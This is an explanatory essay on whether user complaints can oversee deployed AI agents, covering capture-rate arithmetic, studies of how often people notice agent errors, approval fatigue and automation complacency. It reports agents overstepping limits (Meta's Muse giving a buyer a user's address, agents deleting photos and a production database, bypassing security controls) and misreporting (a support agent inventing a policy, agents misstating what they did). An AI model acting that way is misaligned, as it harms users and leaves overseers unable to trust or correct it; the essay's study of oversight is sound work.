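# User complaints as a way to oversee deployed AI agents

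## What does it mean to rely on user complaints to oversee AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Agents moved into everyday use during 2026, and many people who now rely on them have no training in AI or in checking its work. Developers test agents before release and monitor them with software afterwards. Developers, regulators and researchers also learn about agents' mistakes from complaints, which are reports from people who think an agent did something wrong. How well complaints work as oversight depends on how often people notice harm and how often they then report it.

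In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's newly launched agent, deal with the buyers. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that within a day Muse had agreed to a sale and a pickup and had given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about any of it. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that he learned of the visit only afterwards, from Muse.

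Only Robb was in a good position to find out what the agent had done. The buyer knew that nobody had come to the door, but the messages had come from Robb's account, so any complaint he made would probably have been about Robb. Meta runs the agent, but a conversation in which a seller gives out a pickup address looks much like any other sale. Robb posted screenshots on Threads, the posts spread, and David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs contacted him to investigate. But Robb reviews gadgets in public and had treated the sale as an experiment from the start. A seller with no audience might well have apologised to the buyer, told the agent to ask next time (as Robb also did) and done nothing more.

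### Complaints, tests and monitoring

Definitions of an agent vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has set. In the paper's account, a system is more autonomous the more it does between moments of human involvement. A lay user is someone who uses an agent without training in AI or in checking the agent's work.

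Lay users already have considerable responsibility for safety. In their primer *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that builders and policymakers treat the user as the safety mechanism. Users get pause buttons and approval prompts, but they often know too little about the system, and see too little of what it is doing, to know when to use them. Complaining is less demanding than supervising, because users don't have to catch a problem in time to stop it. But they still have to recognise it, and Passi and Singh think failures become harder to notice as agents work more smoothly.

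A complaint is any report by a person that an agent did something wrong, from a thumbs-down to a letter to a regulator. A complaint channel is the route by which a complaint reaches someone able to act on it. Threads worked as one for Robb, although nobody built it for that purpose. Other complaints reach people who have no control over the agent. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* recounts that Davidov called Apple's support line and got the files back through a backup feature. The call solved the family's problem but did nothing to oversee the agent, because Apple had not made it. The deletion went on record because Davidov posted about it on X and an Indian news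 site turned his post into an article. That article is the only source for *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

Tests before release, by contrast, cover only situations that someone has thought of. In red-teaming, for example, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that red-teaming often happens before release and draws on preselected groups rather than on everyone the system will affect. Standard agent safety benchmarks that score resistance to malicious prompts also miss failures that involve no attacker and no dangerous instruction. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 documented incidents and found many of this kind, in which the agent had misread an ordinary request.

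Automated monitoring also looks at real use. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups similar chat transcripts into clusters and has Claude label each cluster. It covers people who would never complain, and it can find uses that nobody anticipated. But it works only from transcripts, and no transcript showed that a stranger was outside Robb's building or that Robb had never meant to invite anyone. A complaint can supply this information because the user knows what they wanted and what they got, but only if the user gets as far as complaining.

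### From a harmful act to a response

Several things must happen before a complaint changes anything. First, the harmful act must leave a trace that the user could see. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a Portland couple's Amazon Alexa recorded a private conversation and sent it to an employee of the husband. Nothing in the exchange with the device showed that this had happened, and the couple found out because the employee told them.

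Even when an agent's error leaves a trace, the user has to notice it. An agent from Lovable, which builds apps for people, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. The error was there in the code, but more than 170 apps shipped with it. Errors are much easier to notice when they have a visible result. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent put 72 unrequested eggs in an online shopping cart. Smith missed them when he checked out the cart himself, but he could hardly have missed them when they were delivered.

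The user must also blame the agent, and not themselves, another person or a company's rules. When customers of the coding tool Cursor asked about a login bug, an AI support agent that signed itself "Sam" attributed the bug to a company policy that did not exist. Customers took the answer for an official statement. Some complained in public and some reported cancelling their subscriptions, but at least at first they were objecting to the policy. A company that sorted those complaints by subject would have filed them under pricing or account rules. Smith could more easily blame his agent. When it suggested that it had misread the eggs line on his shopping list, he could reply that the list had no such line.

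A user who does blame the agent has to decide that reporting it is worth the trouble and find somewhere to do so. Then someone with the power to change something has to read the report, believe it and act. This last step can fail even when the others succeed. Singleton said publicly that Meta had looked into similar earlier reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. On 28 September, Sood wrote that it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority that Robb had unknowingly given it.

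### The capture rate

The steps up to and including the report determine how many harmful acts ever come to anyone's attention in this way. The capture rate is the share of harmful agent acts that end as a usable complaint, meaning one with enough detail for its reader to do something about it. It is a product:

capture rate = (share of harmful acts that leave a visible trace) × (share of those that the user notices) × (share of those that the user blames on the agent) × (share of those that the user reports in usable form)

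Each share applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

Some invented figures show how quickly the product shrinks. They are for illustration only and estimate nothing about any real agent.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Acts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| An agent commits a harmful act | | 1,000 |
| The act leaves a visible trace | 60% | 600 |
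| The user notices the trace | 40% | 240 |
| The user blames the agent | 70% | 168 |
| The user makes a usable report | 6% | about 10 |

The capture rate here is 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.06, or about 1%. Only the last of the four shares looks especially low, but 990 of the 1,000 acts produce no complaint. Of those, 400 leave no trace, 360 leave a trace that the user misses, and 72 lead the user to blame something else. In the remaining 158, the user knows what the agent did but makes no usable report.

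Those losses call for different remedies. If a company made complaining so easy that every user who blamed the agent sent a usable report, it would receive 168 complaints instead of 10, but it would still miss 832 harmful acts. If it instead helped users notice twice as many harmful acts and changed nothing else, it would receive about 20 complaints. Even that is probably optimistic, because the additional harms users notice may be smaller ones that they are less inclined to report.

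An overall rate also averages across very different kinds of harm. When an agent orders eggs that the user didn't request, the user nearly always notices and blames the agent, so at the same 6% reporting rate, 1,000 unwanted deliveries would bring about 60 complaints. If the agent disclosed private data 1,000 times without leaving a visible trace, even conscientious users would not complain, because they wouldn't know it had happened. A company that ranked its agent's faults by number of complaints would therefore rank the unwanted eggs above the privacy breaches.

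### Reading complaints together

A successful complaint may fix one person's problem, but to learn something about the agent, someone has to collect many complaints about it and look for patterns. Dai and colleagues call a system for doing this aggregated individual reporting. Their definition requires a particular system under evaluation, an affected population whose members may report, and an administrator who runs the scheme. The system under evaluation could be ChatGPT, for example, or the algorithm a bank uses to decide on loans. The affected population can include people other than users. For Muse, it could include the buyer who waited outside Robb's building. The administrator may be the system's developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital gathering its doctors' notes on an AI scribe), or an outsider such as a government agency or a nonprofit.

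Three components connect these parties. In individual reporting, members of the affected population describe specific experiences with the system. In aggregation, the administrator interprets the reports together over time to work out how the system behaves. The last component is action. Certain patterns in the reports would lead the administrator to, for example, withdraw a new version, change the rules for its use or start a legal case.

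The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which US health agencies run, fits the definition. Officials investigate when a condition is reported unusually often after a given vaccine, and don't treat any single report as proof. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, focuses on individual cases. It forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Academics who later analysed these complaints in aggregate found troubling trends, which suggests that the information was there all along. The AI Incident Database falls outside the definition for a different reason. It gathers separate events involving any AI system, so its entries cannot give a detailed picture of any one system. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for an AI system that met their definition and was in mainstream use.

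The main argument Dai and colleagues give for building such schemes is that users find problems nobody thought to test for. People use a system for purposes its developers did not foresee, and they know things about their own work, language and circumstances that a tester does not. For example, the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports from YouTube users about recommended videos they regretted watching. The reports supported what many users already suspected about the recommendations, and also revealed that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. Dai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after users complained online.

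These cases show that users can find what developers miss, but not how often, because they are only the cases that people heard about. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit for social media, where the problems that spread are the ones that make a funny or shocking post, while a serious flaw that affects a small group may never get attention. Incident collections have the same limit. Wang and colleagues warn that their 695 cases describe what the public record contains, not how common each kind of failure is.

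Dai and colleagues also concede a more general objection, that reports are a fundamentally flawed source of data. The data are one-sided because people report when they believe something went wrong, not when a task went well. They are also noisy, since some people misjudge what happened, some groups report more readily than others, and a coordinated crowd can flood a channel, as when people "review-bomb" a product. Many affected people may never learn that the channel exists. Dai and colleagues reply that good design can reduce these problems, but that nobody will know by how much until such schemes are running.

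That reply seems fair for some uses of complaints and too hopeful for others. One well-documented complaint is enough to establish that an agent can give a stranger its user's home address, even if the person who complained isn't typical. Working out how often this happens, or whether the latest version does it less, requires some idea of the capture rate, which the complaints don't contain. Statistical methods can correct for some differences in who reports, but only with assumptions or data from elsewhere.

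Either the developer or an outside body can handle complaints, and each has drawbacks that better data would not remove. A developer can check a complaint against its own records of what the agent did and change the agent directly, but it can also ignore what it finds or keep it private. In the case of Muse, Meta investigated complaints against itself. An outside body can publish its findings and put pressure on the developer, but it sees little beyond what people send in, and such projects often run out of money.

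## How often do users notice that an agent has done something wrong?

Nobody appears to have measured how often lay users notice an agent's harmful acts in everyday use. Doing so would require another way to find the failures that users miss. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the errors themselves. In experiments from 2026, people caught from about 14% to about 65% of the errors and unwanted actions that researchers put in front of them. Few of these people were lay users, and in most of the experiments they knew that their job was to check.

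### Hidden defects in code

The most detailed of these experiments is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. In each, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent. Before handing the work in, they had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass. The researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

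Each participant worked under three conditions, twice each:

- **No defect:** the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but still passed. A participant could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running a suitable test.
- **Blatant defect:** the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

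In the billing task, for example, the silent defect made the function ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%) they chose 4 or 5, so they would have had no reason to complain about the result. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

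To complain, a user has to notice a problem but doesn't have to be able to fix it, and participants were slightly better at noticing defects than at fixing them. They noticed the defect in 32 of 71 cases (45%). They recognised 30 of these through their own tests, though they failed to fix four, and they found and fixed the other two by other means. In most of the 39 cases where they missed the defect, they had made some effort to find one. In 23, they did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested for a problem that wasn't there, and in another five, their own test exposed the defect but they didn't recognise it. In the remaining six, they relied on the automatic checks alone.

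Skill made a large difference. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but the trend is unsurprising. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants caught 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times.

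A blatant defect may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a blatant one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled the rate. Across all sequences, participants did no better after a blatant defect than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, users would tend to report silent defects just after blatant ones, even if the silent defects were spread evenly.

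There is better evidence that feedback helps. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had actually worked. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They ran extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. Some of the gain may come from practice, and people who use agents at home rarely get this kind of feedback.

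### Everyday tasks on the web

People who can't read code may still be able to tell whether an agent has ordered the right pizza. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that operates a web browser and tasks that need no programming. The participants worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents, so they probably had an advantage over most users. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants.

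One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

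In the last study, participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes for each and could use the web. For half the answers they saw the agent's usual record of its steps, and for the rest they saw a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Overall accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the new display, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as a meaningful improvement. Their accuracy and confidence figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

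The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence rating for those answers rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier round of the research, participants had often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a tidier account of those steps doesn't necessarily prevent that mistake.

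Involving users earlier has a similar limitation. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents as daily assistants and found that participants who helped plan and carry out a task could correct some of the agent's wrong actions. But helping did not bring their trust closer to what the agent deserved. According to the paper, this is probably because users notice the risks only when the agent's plan is visibly poor.

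### Lay users and unwanted actions

The best evidence on lay users comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 American adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and banking. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. A group of 34 participants had to approve or deny every action after reading a plain-language description of it. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the assistant's tasks, or 40%.

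| Action beyond the task | Participants who approved it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

These participants could tell necessary actions from extra ones to some extent, since they approved 94% of the necessary ones. Approving an extra action also doesn't prove that someone failed to notice it was extra. Many people would be glad to have an assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and without that call, the approval rate for extra actions falls to 32%.

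Before the simulation, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle some of the same actions. A separate group of 35 then set general rules for the assistant, and for most kinds of action they told it to ask them each time. When it later asked to do things they had earlier said it should never do, they approved 24 of 56 requests. This result is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may not have been reading closely. Participants who had to decide on every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each, but still reported feeling in control.

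Participants had nothing at stake in the simulation, which paid $10 and took about 11 minutes. They might take more care with their own money and messages. But Yan gave them a plain description of each action before it happened, and they had nothing else to do. The 60% that this group blocked probably overestimates how many people would notice something an agent had already done while they were busy elsewhere.

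### What an approval proves

Approval rates are much higher in real use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they give plans much more thought than individual commands.

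Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study, to find out whether people were reading permission requests. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

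Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm, and this could well have lowered the 13.6%. The low stakes explain the drop over the course of a session less convincingly, because they were just as low at the beginning. Anthropic had already called this pattern "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

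Even an attentive user can only judge what a request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users who keep approving requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent.

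When Meta looked into complaints about Muse, it answered in part that the agent had correctly asked for permission. A record of approval shows that somebody accepted a request, but it is weak evidence that the user understood what would happen. A company that rejects complaints because the user approved the action will reject some valid ones.

Permission requests are also becoming rarer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automatic check would become the default in most of its Claude apps, beyond the coding agent. If the check works as well there as in Anthropic's tests, users will suffer fewer harmful acts, but they will have to discover any that it misses from the results. Wang and colleagues found that what users can see and stop depends on how much the agent does before a human is next involved. They cite a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production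 database, and the founder learned of it only when the deletion was complete.

### Which failures are hardest to notice?

Noticeability is how easily a user can tell that a given kind of failure has happened. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared it across many kinds of failure in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They began with 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI. They used a language model to help identify 4,367 posts that described an agent failing the person who had given it a task. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, such as ignoring an instruction, continuing to run without making progress and exposing private information.

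They then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure, said whether they had met each kind themselves, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind.

The kinds that participants judged more severe were generally those they expected to be harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of items in two lists. Here one list ranks the 23 kinds by severity and the other ranks them by noticeability. If no items tie, the formula is:

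rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two lists. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that four failures rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for severity and 4, 3, 1 and 2 for noticeability. The differences are 3, 1, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8.

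For the 23 real kinds of failure, the correlation was −0.61, a clear tendency with many exceptions. The failures that participants considered both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking drastic action without asking and misreporting what the agent had done. If the participants were right, users will complain least about some of the most serious failures.

But participants were giving their expectations, and nobody tested whether they could detect these failures. The correlation may also overstate the problem. People may judge a failure to be serious partly because it is hidden. Participants who had encountered a kind of failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did participants who hadn't encountered it but thought it plausible. A common failure would therefore tend to be rated less severe and more noticeable than a rare one, even if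 it was no milder or more visible.

The survey also doesn't show whether a kind of failure is rare or people just miss it. Only one of 14 raters had experienced an agent exposing private information, as far as they knew. More participants tended to report experiencing the kinds of failure that they thought were easier to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46), as we would expect if some people had experienced the less noticeable kinds without realising.

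### What people remember and what they post

Before showing survey participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Nobody mentioned over-positivity (excessive flattery or apology in response to feedback), although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it (81%) said they had experienced it.

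Some of these gaps would arise by chance because each person described only one occasion. If 36 people each named one of 23 equally likely kinds, about five kinds would go unmentioned. But how often people recalled a kind was also almost unrelated to how many people had experienced it (rank correlation −0.06). A user may well notice a problem, think little of it and have nothing to report when asked for complaints a month later. A complaint channel that prompts people with examples would probably collect a wider range of failures than one with an empty text box.

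Reddit was no better as a guide to what participants had experienced. The rank correlation between how often a kind of failure appeared there and how many participants had encountered it was 0.03. Exposure of private information made up 2.5% of the failures described on Reddit and over-positivity 1.3%, although far more participants had encountered over-positivity. People are probably more inclined to post about a privacy leak than about an agent that apologises too much.

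Posts and experience may be related even though the correlation is so close to zero. With about 16 raters for each kind, the estimates of experience are rough, and random error tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The two measures also count different things, since someone who has met a failure once and someone who meets it daily both count as having experienced it. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the most discussed failures as the most common.

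### From these participants to lay users

Neither of the two most detailed studies involved lay users. Everyone in *Looks Fine to Me* could program at least a little, and 45% of the participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* worked in software engineering. One participant in the second study described checking a list of every change to the code instead of trusting the agent's summary. Most people who use an agent to build an app wouldn't know that such a list existed. For technical errors like these, the 16.7% that beginners fixed is probably a better guide to how lay users would do than the overall 39%, though even those beginners could write simple programs.

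Lay users should notice mistakes reasonably well when an agent gets their own plans, purchases or friends wrong and they can see the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, knowledge of programming helped users notice mistakes, but familiarity with agents did not, and in many everyday tasks the user is the person who knows most. Matt Smith did not need technical skill to know that he hadn't asked for 72 eggs. Lay users will do worse when they ask an agent for something they could not have done or judged themselves, which is often why they use one.

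The experiments also differ from everyday use in two ways that have opposite effects on how often people notice mistakes. Most of the experiments asked people to check the agent's work. The 14 participants in *HANSEL* (2026) had to judge a web agent's answers, and the 22 in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent to oversee it. At home, people hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else, and will often check less. But they also have more time to notice a mistake. An experiment ends after an hour or so, while a customer may see on a bank statement weeks later that a refund is missing, though by then they may not remember that an agent handled it.

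## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Someone who hands a task to an agent so they can do something else is in much the same position as a pilot using an autopilot. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people operated a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

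For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine was constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. Some of the constant routines were poor, so people may relax because automation is predictable, not only because it is good.

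Participants who had nothing to do except monitor the systems detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. In most of the experiments with agents, people also had the advantage of having no other task.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks competing for their attention, they shift it away from the one that seems to be running well on its own. A user who knows that agents make mistakes could therefore still fail to look for them while busy with something else. Experts are also prone to complacency, and simple practice does not overcome it.

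Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when it is wrong. Suppose an agent summarises a contract and wrongly states that there is no cancellation fee. A complacent user doesn't check the summary against the contract because the agent's summaries are usually fine. A user with automation bias may have the contract open at the right page and still accept the summary. Parasuraman and Manzey also count it as automation bias when people overlook a problem because the automation gave no warning. This is close to complacency, and they regard the two as overlapping. They found automation bias in experts and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

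People may stop checking automation partly because they trust advice in general. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians received advice about chest X-rays. Those given inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

A complacent user may still notice the error later, when the wrong goods arrive or a payment fails. But someone who has accepted a wrong explanation, as Cursor's customers did, has less reason to check again.

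### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that across a range of tasks, making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

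Rarity could make people worse at telling targets from everything else, or just less willing to say that they have found one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using both the hit rate (the share of targets that people report) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that they report as targets):

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

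Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person with a higher criterion needs more evidence before reporting a target. Suppose a screener has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% when targets are common. The sensitivity is 1 − (−1), or 2, and the criterion is 0. When targets become rare, the hit rate falls to 69% and the false alarm rate to 7%. The sensitivity is still about 2, but the criterion has risen to about 0.5, and the screener misses 31% of targets instead of 16%.

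Real searchers behave much like this hypothetical one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion rose substantially when targets were rare, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

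The effect was also larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of agents seldom get such regular confirmation, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. Feedback improved detection in the silent-defect experiment with programmers, but the defects in that experiment were common, and the feedback showed the programmers how many they had missed.

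### A more reliable agent can hide more of its errors

In an airport-screening game, players spotted 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study behind these figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by a similar amount.

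The table applies these detection rates to two imaginary agents that each carry out 100,000 tasks. The error rates are invented, and nobody has shown that users notice agents' errors as often as players notice forbidden items.

| | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share that users notice | 92% | 27% |
| Errors noticed | 1,840 | 27 |
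| Errors unnoticed | 160 | 73 |

Although the second agent makes 20 times fewer errors, the share that users miss rises from 8% to 73%. Users are still better off with it, since the number of unnoticed errors also falls. But the number of noticed errors falls by a factor of 68, so anyone who judged by those alone would greatly overestimate the improvement.

The number of unnoticed errors even rises if the share that users miss grows by a larger factor than the total number of errors shrinks. In the table, that share grows about ninefold. If it grew as much but errors fell only fivefold, to 400, users would miss 292 errors instead of 160.

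Players also seemed to adjust to how often each particular item appeared, not just to how often they found something forbidden. If agents' users do the same, frequent small mistakes won't keep them alert to a rare serious one. Someone who regularly corrects an agent's choice of groceries may be no more likely to notice that it has shared a private document.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

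None of this means that people should check everything. Checking takes time, and a user who spends it on a reliable agent loses much of the benefit of having one. In simple terms, a check is worth making when:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent gets one grocery order in 200 wrong, a mistake costs $10, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. Each check saves 4 cents on average, which few people would consider worth a minute of their time. If the agent instead makes a $5,000 mistake in one bank transfer in 200, the same check saves $20 on average, so a user who checks transfers but not grocery orders isn't being complacent.

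This defence depends on the user knowing roughly how often the agent fails, which is difficult when errors are silent. A user who notices 27% of errors will think the agent fails about a quarter as often as it does. If they then check less, they will notice even fewer errors and trust it more.

Users may also miss serious omissions when they check only the answer to the question they asked. Shin gave four models written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, more dangerous finding. The models mentioned the second finding in 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and almost every time when asked for all significant findings. A user could confirm that everything about the nodule was correct and trust the answer more, even though it left out the more dangerous finding.

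The defence also fails when the loss falls on someone else, because users have less reason to count it. An agent's past record may stop being a good guide after the developer updates the agent. Not checking can also be sensible for each user but bad for users as a whole. If an agent makes the same small mistake for a million people, looking for it may not be worth any one person's time, but the total loss could be large and the developer would get no complaints.

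### Planting errors to keep people alert

To partly make up for the rarity of real threats, airport screening systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught a planted threat, and their supervisors can see who is missing too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require such projection, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

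Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. With one planted display added for every three real ones, they found 74.4% of the real targets, a modest rise from 68.7% without planting. In another experiment, planting only one of the two letters didn't help people find the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often. If checking an agent works similarly, planting wrong payment amounts would teach users to check amounts but might not help them spot a wrong recipient.

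More alert people may also raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe added planted targets to a simulated cancer screening task, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also reported more that weren't there, and were about as good as before at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. For a company that handles complaints, the equivalent would be more valid reports and more mistaken ones.

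Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials. Airports avoid this problem by planting threats continually, and Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the system helps today, because the performance data are classified.

Simpler remedies sometimes work. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance, although Chen and Howe say this does not help with harder searches. An undo button could therefore help a user who approves a reversible action too quickly. It would help less if the user wasn't paying attention, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most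 misses to inattention.

An employer could test whether staff check an agent's work by planting errors in it and stopping them before they did any harm. A company would find it harder to justify testing people at home with a false bank charge. Those who noticed the charge might complain, and the company would have to separate their complaints from the real ones.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

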